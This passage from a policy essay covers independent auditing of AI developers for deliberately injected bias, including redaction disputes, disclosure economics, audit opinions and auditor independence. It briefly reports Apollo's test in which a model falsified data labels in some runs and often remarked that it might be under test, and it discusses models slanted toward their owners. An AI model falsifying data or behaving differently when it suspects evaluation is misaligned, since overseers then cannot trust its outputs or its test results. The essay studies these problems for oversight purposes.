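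Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that withholding the information "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

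There is little sign that Anthropic removed evidence that contradicts the published conclusion. METR saw everything it describes as redacted and still reached its conclusion, and White's letter broadly agrees with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suspects that the full evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public part. The redactions also fit Anthropic's stated motive. According to Mowshowitz, they included an analysis of what might slow research down, and such an analysis would be useful to a rival.

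Anthropic's earlier risk report, from August, gives more reason for concern. In the public version, Anthropic described AI's effect on the pace of its research as large but still short of a doubling. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could make that criticism because it had read the private version.

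Auditors can also judge whether a developer's redactions are justified. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by AI, METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions justified on balance. Readers who don't trust METR would need a second evaluator with the same access, who could check METR's reasoning without revealing Anthropic's secrets to competitors.

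### X and the French prosecutors

In January 2025 Éric Bothorel, a member of the French parliament, complained to prosecutors that biased algorithms might be distorting what people saw on X. In July the Paris prosecutor's office brought in police to investigate whether the company had manipulated its algorithm and extracted data fraudulently. Investigators asked for the recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts, and X at first refused outright.

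On 21 July X announced that it had not complied. It denied the allegations, called the investigation politically motivated and said it had a legal right to refuse. It objected particularly to David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, two researchers it believed would examine the algorithm, and accused them of hostility towards X. Chavalarias had promoted a campaign to help people leave the platform. Panahi told Reuters he had no part in the investigation and that someone had mentioned his name by mistake.

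The prosecutors later widened the case to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes produced by Grok. On 3 February 2026 they searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, and summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for voluntary interviews. The prosecutor's office said it wanted to make sure X complied with French law. X called the search political theatre.

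In August 2026 X published much of its ranking code and the numerical weights. If X could publish these safely, secrecy seems a weak reason for having refused to show investigators equivalent material, though X's main stated reasons were political. The publication does not resolve Bothorel's complaint either, because X has replaced much of the system since he made it.

X's refusal to submit its algorithm for examination when prosecutors asked doesn't establish that it manipulated anything, because a company might also refuse if it believed the investigators had already made up their minds. The prosecutors could test that explanation by proposing experts with no history of campaigning for or against X. If X rejected them too, its objection to the two researchers would look more like an excuse.

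### Is silence evidence?

Economists have a precise version of the common argument that a company with nothing to hide would open its files. It is called the "unraveling" result, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published it in 1981. Suppose every AI company's training has a fairness score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and customers pay more for a model they expect to be fair. Each company can reveal its true score or say nothing.

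If all the companies stayed silent, customers would assume each had the average score, 50. Every company above 50 would then do better to reveal its score. Customers would realise that the companies still silent score between 0 and 50, and would assume 25. Companies above 25 would then have a reason to reveal their scores, and so on, until only the lowest-scoring company had nothing to gain by doing so. Customers would then assume that any silent company has the lowest possible score.

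This depends first on disclosure being free. Trade secrets make it expensive, because competitors can read whatever customers read. Let *c* be the cost of disclosure, in points on the same scale, and let *x* be the score at which a company is indifferent. Companies below *x* stay silent, so customers assume they score *x*/2 on average. Therefore:

*x* − *c* = *x*/2, so *x* = 2*c*

If disclosure costs 30 points, every company that scores below 60 stays silent, including some that are fairer than average. If it costs 50 or more, no company discloses, so customers learn nothing from silence. Robert Verrecchia published a model of this kind in 1983.

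The argument also depends on customers being able to verify what a company reveals. A company can show an auditor a fair dataset, but it can't show that it used no other dataset unless it has records that prove provenance. If customers therefore discount what companies reveal, an honest company gains less by revealing it.

Customers must also know that the information exists. A company that never tested its model for favouritism has no score to disclose and may have no way to prove that. Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. If half the companies in the example didn't know their scores, only those that knew they scored above about 41 would disclose. Customers would assume that a silent company scored about 41, so silence would lower their estimate only slightly and wouldn't prove that the company was hiding a bad score.

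Finally, customers have to notice that the developer withheld information and care about it. Most people who use a chatbot will never hear that its maker turned down an auditor.

So the argument is weak when someone demands that a company publish its whole training pipeline. It is stronger when the request is narrow and confidential. An auditor can work out how much a refusal matters with Bayes' rule:

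odds of a slant after refusal = odds before × (chance that a slanting company refuses / chance that an honest one refuses)

Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a company deliberately slanted its model. The auditor asks for all the reinforcement-learning data, which 95% of slanting companies and 80% of honest ones would refuse to provide. A refusal raises the probability only to about 6%. The auditor then asks to read the history of changes to the system prompt, on the company's premises and under a confidentiality agreement. If 95% of slanting companies but only 10% of honest ones would refuse this, a refusal on its own would raise the probability from 5% to about 33%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But auditors can give honest companies fewer reasons to refuse by asking for less and protecting it better. Even a 33% probability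 would justify only further investigation, not a finding that the company had slanted its model.

### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

Financial auditors can respond to missing evidence without guessing why it is missing. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, they issue a *qualified opinion* if the gap could hide an error that is large enough to matter but would affect only a limited area of the accounts. In it, they approve the accounts "except for" the possible effects of the gap. If the error could affect the accounts as a whole, they issue a *disclaimer*, in which they state that they have no opinion. An *adverse opinion*, by contrast, requires enough evidence to show that the accounts are seriously wrong.

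When managers impose the limit, auditors first ask them to remove it and then take the matter to the board. If the gap is serious enough, the auditors may resign. The table applies the same opinions to the claim that nobody trained a model to favour its owner.

| What the auditors received or found | Opinion | What they could say |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records of training, with no sign of favouritism | Unmodified | The evidence supports the claim |
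| Everything except the reward model from one short stage; checkpoints before and after it treated the owner and its rivals alike | Qualified | The evidence supports the claim, except for possible effects of that stage that the tests didn't bring out |
| Records of one part of training only | Disclaimer | No opinion on the claim |
| A grading instruction that penalised criticism of the owner, and evidence that it affected training | Adverse | The claim is false |

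Qualified opinions are harder to justify for AI models than for financial accounts. If an auditor can't inspect one warehouse, the possible error is limited to roughly the value of its contents. A short stage of training can change how a model answers every question about its owner, so even a small gap may affect the whole model. In the table's second row, the auditors could estimate the gap's maximum effect only because they had checkpoints from before and after it. Without such checkpoints, they should issue a disclaimer.

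By this standard, if Apollo saw only one part of one model's training, it would have to disclaim any opinion on most of OpenAI's four claims. It came close to issuing a disclaimer in September 2026, after testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for an earlier OpenAI model, but in 41–51% of samples it mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

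Auditors may also receive a company's evidence and find it too weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and didn't think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model. An auditor can reject such an argument without claiming that its conclusion is false.

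A disclaimer can badly damage a listed company because lenders and stock exchanges expect audited accounts, but an AI company that receives one can keep selling its model unless someone imposes a consequence.

### What would make withholding costly

The most direct consequence of withholding information is a fine. The EU can fine a developer that refuses a lawful request under the AI Act. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under a different law, the Digital Services Act, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. But a fine doesn't produce the missing evidence, and a company may prefer to pay it if releasing the evidence would cost more in lost customers and lawsuits. A penalty that grows each day until the company hands over the files would work better. Regulators also need to make a specific request before imposing a fine, because otherwise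 they can't prove that the company refused.

Authorities can instead take the evidence, as the French prosecutors tried to do by searching X's offices. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would be harder to decline than the House of Commons committee's letter. It would work for existing documents, but wouldn't by itself let anyone query a checkpoint or retrain a model. Legislators might also leak what they learn, so Anthropic would have more reason to worry about helping its rivals than it does with METR. A court or regulator could reduce this risk by appointing an expert to read the evidence confidentially on its behalf.

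A government can also refuse to buy a model unless the developer allows an audit, and it doesn't have to prove an offence to do so. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. His order let suppliers demonstrate this with system prompts, specifications or test results, and told officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Such evidence could expose a slant in a system prompt, but probably not one in a reward model. Officials who decide what counts as neutral could also use contracts to impose their own slant. A government could avoid this by requiring access for an independent auditor and setting no conditions on the model's opinions. Such a requirement would have no influence over companies that don't want the government's business.

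None of these measures would reliably uncover false records or spoken orders. Employees are more likely to know about them, but they can lose their jobs for talking. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety evaluator without going through proper channels, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026). NPR reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

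OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, since a company can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. Even so, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a file that isn't on the approved list. A law could protect staff who give relevant information to an accredited auditor bound to confidentiality. Such disclosures would be safer for the company than a leak to a newspaper, and the law would cover an employee who suspects a slant but not a catastrophe. The auditor would still need to check the information, because whistleblowers can be wrong or have grudges.

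Outside tests are the only remedy that needs no permission. They can't show why a model behaves as it does, but they can make the other remedies more effective by giving an auditor something specific to ask about. If a model began to favour its owner after an update in March, for example, the auditor could ask for the changes made to the system prompt and grading instructions in the weeks before the update. The company would find it hard to argue that such a small request would reveal how it trains its models.

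## Who could carry out such audits

Auditors have to understand what a company shows them, keep its secrets and report findings it dislikes. The main candidates, each with a serious weakness, are university scientists and national academies, non-profit evaluators, government institutes, accounting and security firms, and a new public body.

### Comparing the candidates

Nobody has tested these candidates on the same audit, so the table gives only rough judgements of how well each would find injected bias.

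| Candidate | Independence | Technical skill | Security | Capacity | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University scientists and national academies | Often good, though companies fund some research | Strong, but few have seen a commercial training run | Weak on campus, better at the developer's offices | Many people, few free for months | Usually high |
| Non-profit evaluators | Some refuse fees, but all need the developer's goodwill | Among the best outside the developers | Depends on the developer's equipment and premises | Small | Disputed |
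| Government institutes | Free of company money, but not of politics | Strong in Britain, uneven elsewhere | Strong | Moderate | Depends on trust in the government |
| Accounting and security firms | Usually paid by the company they check | Strong on records and computer systems, weaker on models | Strong | Large | Mixed, after past accounting scandals |
| New public body | Could be strong, with protected funding | None at first | Could be strong | Would take years to build | Depends on who runs it |

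Academics and campaigners have sometimes found problems that official testers missed. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of facial recognition. The US standards institute, NIST, tested commercial systems regularly for years without measuring how well they worked on different groups. After an outside audit, Gender Shades, drew attention to the question, NIST found that systems could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

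Universities also have many people with the right skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and professors to do audit work for extra income. But few academics can leave their teaching and research to spend months in a developer's offices. National academies are better suited to writing standards or settling disputed findings. The US National Academies work largely through committees of volunteers, whose studies often take more than a year, and by then a company may have replaced the model.

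Britain's AI Security Institute has more staff than any of the non-profits. Brundage and colleagues say it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its safety evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. When the institute dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, so political slant may fall outside its remit. A government institute also can't credibly clear a model of favouring its own government.

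Commercial firms have more experience with confidential records. Accounting firms routinely handle the secrets of competing clients, and security firms have established methods for testing computer systems. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for its clients. But clients can misuse a hired expert's work. Raji and colleagues cite the example of HireVue, a maker of hiring software that was audited by the consulting firm ORCAA. HireVue kept control of the audit's publication, and the way it presented the audit led to a dispute.

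The computer scientist Deborah Raji proposed a public alternative in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). The US Federal Trade Commission would let certified outside auditors use its legal access to companies, and a national incident reporting system would help decide what to audit. Users' reports of odd answers could help auditors decide where to look for injected bias. But Raji and colleagues note that regulators lack the capacity for such audits, and a 2022 bill would have given the commission only 75 new posts.

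A mixed team looks more realistic than any one of these candidates. A technical non-profit could examine the model and its training data, an accounting or security firm could check the records, and a public body could guarantee access. Brundage and colleagues think one small team is enough for AAL-1, but that AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors and AAL-4 probably needs government involvement. They would make one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, because members of a mixed team may each assume someone else has checked a file.

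### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor is independent if the company can't reward a favourable report or punish an unfavourable one, and if the auditor has no other strong reason to want a particular result. Money, job prospects, friendships, shared beliefs and the company's control over publication can all undermine independence. The need for access can too, since even an evaluator that refuses payment may soften its criticism in the hope of getting access to the next model.

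Companies pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone can't disqualify an auditor. Brundage and colleagues say the fee must not depend on the result, but accept that an auditor may still want next year's contract. Rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist AI auditor would struggle to stay below those limits. If it worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and earned the same from each, every client would provide about 17% of its fees.

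For AAL-3, they would require funding from another source, such as an insurer, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, but a model that favours its owner's products may never lead to an insurance claim, so a levy seems better suited to funding audits for injected bias.

Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment covering more than 400 plants, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for about half the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their emissions. Because the experiment changed several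 rules at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment system.

Former employees of the company who become its auditors know where the records are and which explanations sound wrong, but they may be checking a friend's work or their own. They may also hold shares that are hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and impose waiting periods on moves between the company and the auditor, in either direction. Recent employees could still do specific technical jobs under someone else's supervision. In a search for injected bias, they should at least not audit any stage of training they worked on.

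Computing credits are easier to accept if the auditor can spend them only on the audit. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Credits that an auditor can also use for its own research are a form of income and should count towards any limit on fees. Using the company's own AI agents to read its records creates another risk, because the audit would rely on a model suspected of favouring its owner to analyse evidence about that owner. The auditor should repeat part of the analysis with another developer's model.

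OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, but a company could use it to keep out a persistent investigator. Requiring the company to explain each rejection to someone outside its management would make this harder.

Goodfire's pilot is the hardest to call independent, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Any firm that a client might buy has a reason to keep that client happy, although the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its freedom.

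Working inside a company can also weaken auditors' independence, even if the company doesn't pay them. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that embedded auditors go for drinks with the staff and come to see them almost as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Replacing the team regularly would help, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

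### The dispute over effective altruism

In September 2026, critics singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for close ties both to the effective altruism movement and to the companies they would oversee, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its followers regard advanced AI as a danger to humanity, and its donors have funded much of the research on AI safety.

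The critics could point out that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. They could also point to an Anthropic employee who had left to work at METR, which evaluates Anthropic. Some White House officials and AI executives likewise saw the existing safety groups as a whole as too close to the top companies.

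METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that people from the developers are well qualified to evaluate models.

METR's reply addresses the worries about money and the timing of one appointment, but not the worry about a shared outlook. If a company's safety staff and its auditors have the same beliefs about what matters, they may overlook the same things. For example, they might study whether a model could escape human control but not whether it recommends its owner's products. The agreements of autumn 2026 do emphasize escape from human control, although the companies helped choose that emphasis.

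However, a shared outlook doesn't show that a finding is wrong. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence that it isn't just protecting its friends. The White House prefers that the industry police itself, and an official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise. That approach wouldn't solve the critics' complaint, because the companies' own staff are closer to them than METR is.

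A public register of auditors' financial and personal ties would help, as would a second auditor from a different background, such as a security firm. If the audit is about political slant, the auditors' party politics may matter more than their views on effective altruism. A team with members from opposing parties would be easier to trust.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals have the skill, but they would gain from finding fault and from learning how the other company trains its models.

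### Costs and staff

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Continuous work at AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as very uncertain, and some of the authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits.

Apollo Research planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years. If each person costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the staff would cost $600,000, roughly the top of the range for AAL-1. However, the original plan included training data and intervention records, which are closer to what AAL-2 requires. Transluce's six-week pilot fits the shorter end of AAL-1. Computing is extra, and the AI agents in the Hugging Face investigation alone cost about $400,000.

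Even so, people are scarcer than money. The AI Security Institute's annual funding would pay for more than a dozen audits at $5 million each. But Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. Placing a permanent team of six at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take 36 people, between half and all of METR's and Apollo's combined staff at the time.

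Six people may also be too few to examine a whole pipeline. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise "that role can't be audited". To audit for injected bias, the team would need people who have built data filters, trained reward models and run logging systems, as well as someone who knows how to interview witnesses. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators get too few resources.

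Fear of lawsuits could further reduce the number of willing auditors. Auditors are much smaller than the companies they examine, and accusing a company of deliberate bias is more likely to provoke a lawsuit than reporting a low benchmark score. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They want the protection to be narrow so that the developer and the auditor don't both escape liability for the same harm.

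### Learning to read a training run

Auditors need to see training records from the most advanced models to learn how to read them, but developers are reluctant to show these records to people without that skill. Apollo Research calls this a "chicken-and-egg situation". It affects what outsiders can do even when a company invites them in. For one set of large worst-case experiments, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods instead of running the tests themselves, because the work needed infrastructure and expertise rarely found outside the major developers.

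Apollo proposes that the developer and the evaluator work out the methods together on an old run or on the data between two checkpoints. An old run would show auditors what ordinary reward data looks like, which would help them notice an odd rule in a newer run. The data between two checkpoints reveals less, and if the developer chooses which data to share, the auditor may learn to recognise only the problems the developer already knows about.

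Auditors could also practise on published pipelines such as Olmo and Apertus without needing permission. Researchers could introduce a slant into a copy of one and have trainees search the data, code and checkpoints for it. This wouldn't fully prepare them to audit a leading company, whose reinforcement-learning records are much larger.

Apollo Research is sceptical that developers will open their records so that auditors can find expensive mistakes for them, since developers are already better than outsiders at finding problems that hurt a model's performance. Outsiders are more useful for problems that developers have little reason to look for. A slant ordered by a company's own leaders is an extreme example, because no product team would gain from exposing it. Apollo adds that an outside group can spread the cost of its expertise across developers, but only if more than one takes part.

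The quickest way to get people who can read these records is to hire them from the developers. The most skilled audit teams in the next few years are therefore likely to have the closest ties to the companies. Waiting periods before former employees can work as auditors will make the shortage of skilled auditors worse.

### Accrediting auditors and checking their work

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to show who is qualified. Accredited auditors would need a basic grounding in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn further certificates in subjects such as alignment or information security. People without accreditation could still learn by doing limited technical work. Governments could require accredited auditors when they buy AI services.

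A certificate would be better evidence of an auditor's skill if candidates had to pass a practical test. An examiner could give them several small pipelines, some with a planted bias and some without, and score their reports. The clean pipelines are essential because otherwise an auditor who reports bias in every pipeline would get full marks.

Accredited auditors can still do poor work, so Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It inspects and can punish the firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a private non-profit that could pay staff more than a government agency can, and its standards would need government approval. It could check an audit by giving a second team the same access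 and comparing the conclusions. Several governments would help choose its board, so that none could control it alone. That would be especially valuable if auditors were checking whether an AI system was slanted towards one of those governments.

Research on the PCAOB suggests that such a body can improve audits. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those in countries that didn't allow its inspections. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

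Inspections haven't made poor audits rare. The board's staff reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, though the board selects many audits for review because they look risky. The board has also had trouble with staff moving to the firms it inspects. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that it had, among other things, changed past audit work after obtaining confidential plans for the board's inspections. Some of the people involved had joined KPMG from the board.

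Careless auditors are easier to identify in finance than in AI. False accounts often come to light when a company runs out of cash or has to correct its figures, and everyone can then see which auditor approved them. A hidden slant in a model may never be discovered, so a careless AI auditor could keep a perfect reputation for years. An oversight body would have to test auditors itself, for example by arranging with a developer to hide a harmless slant among the records before the auditors arrive.
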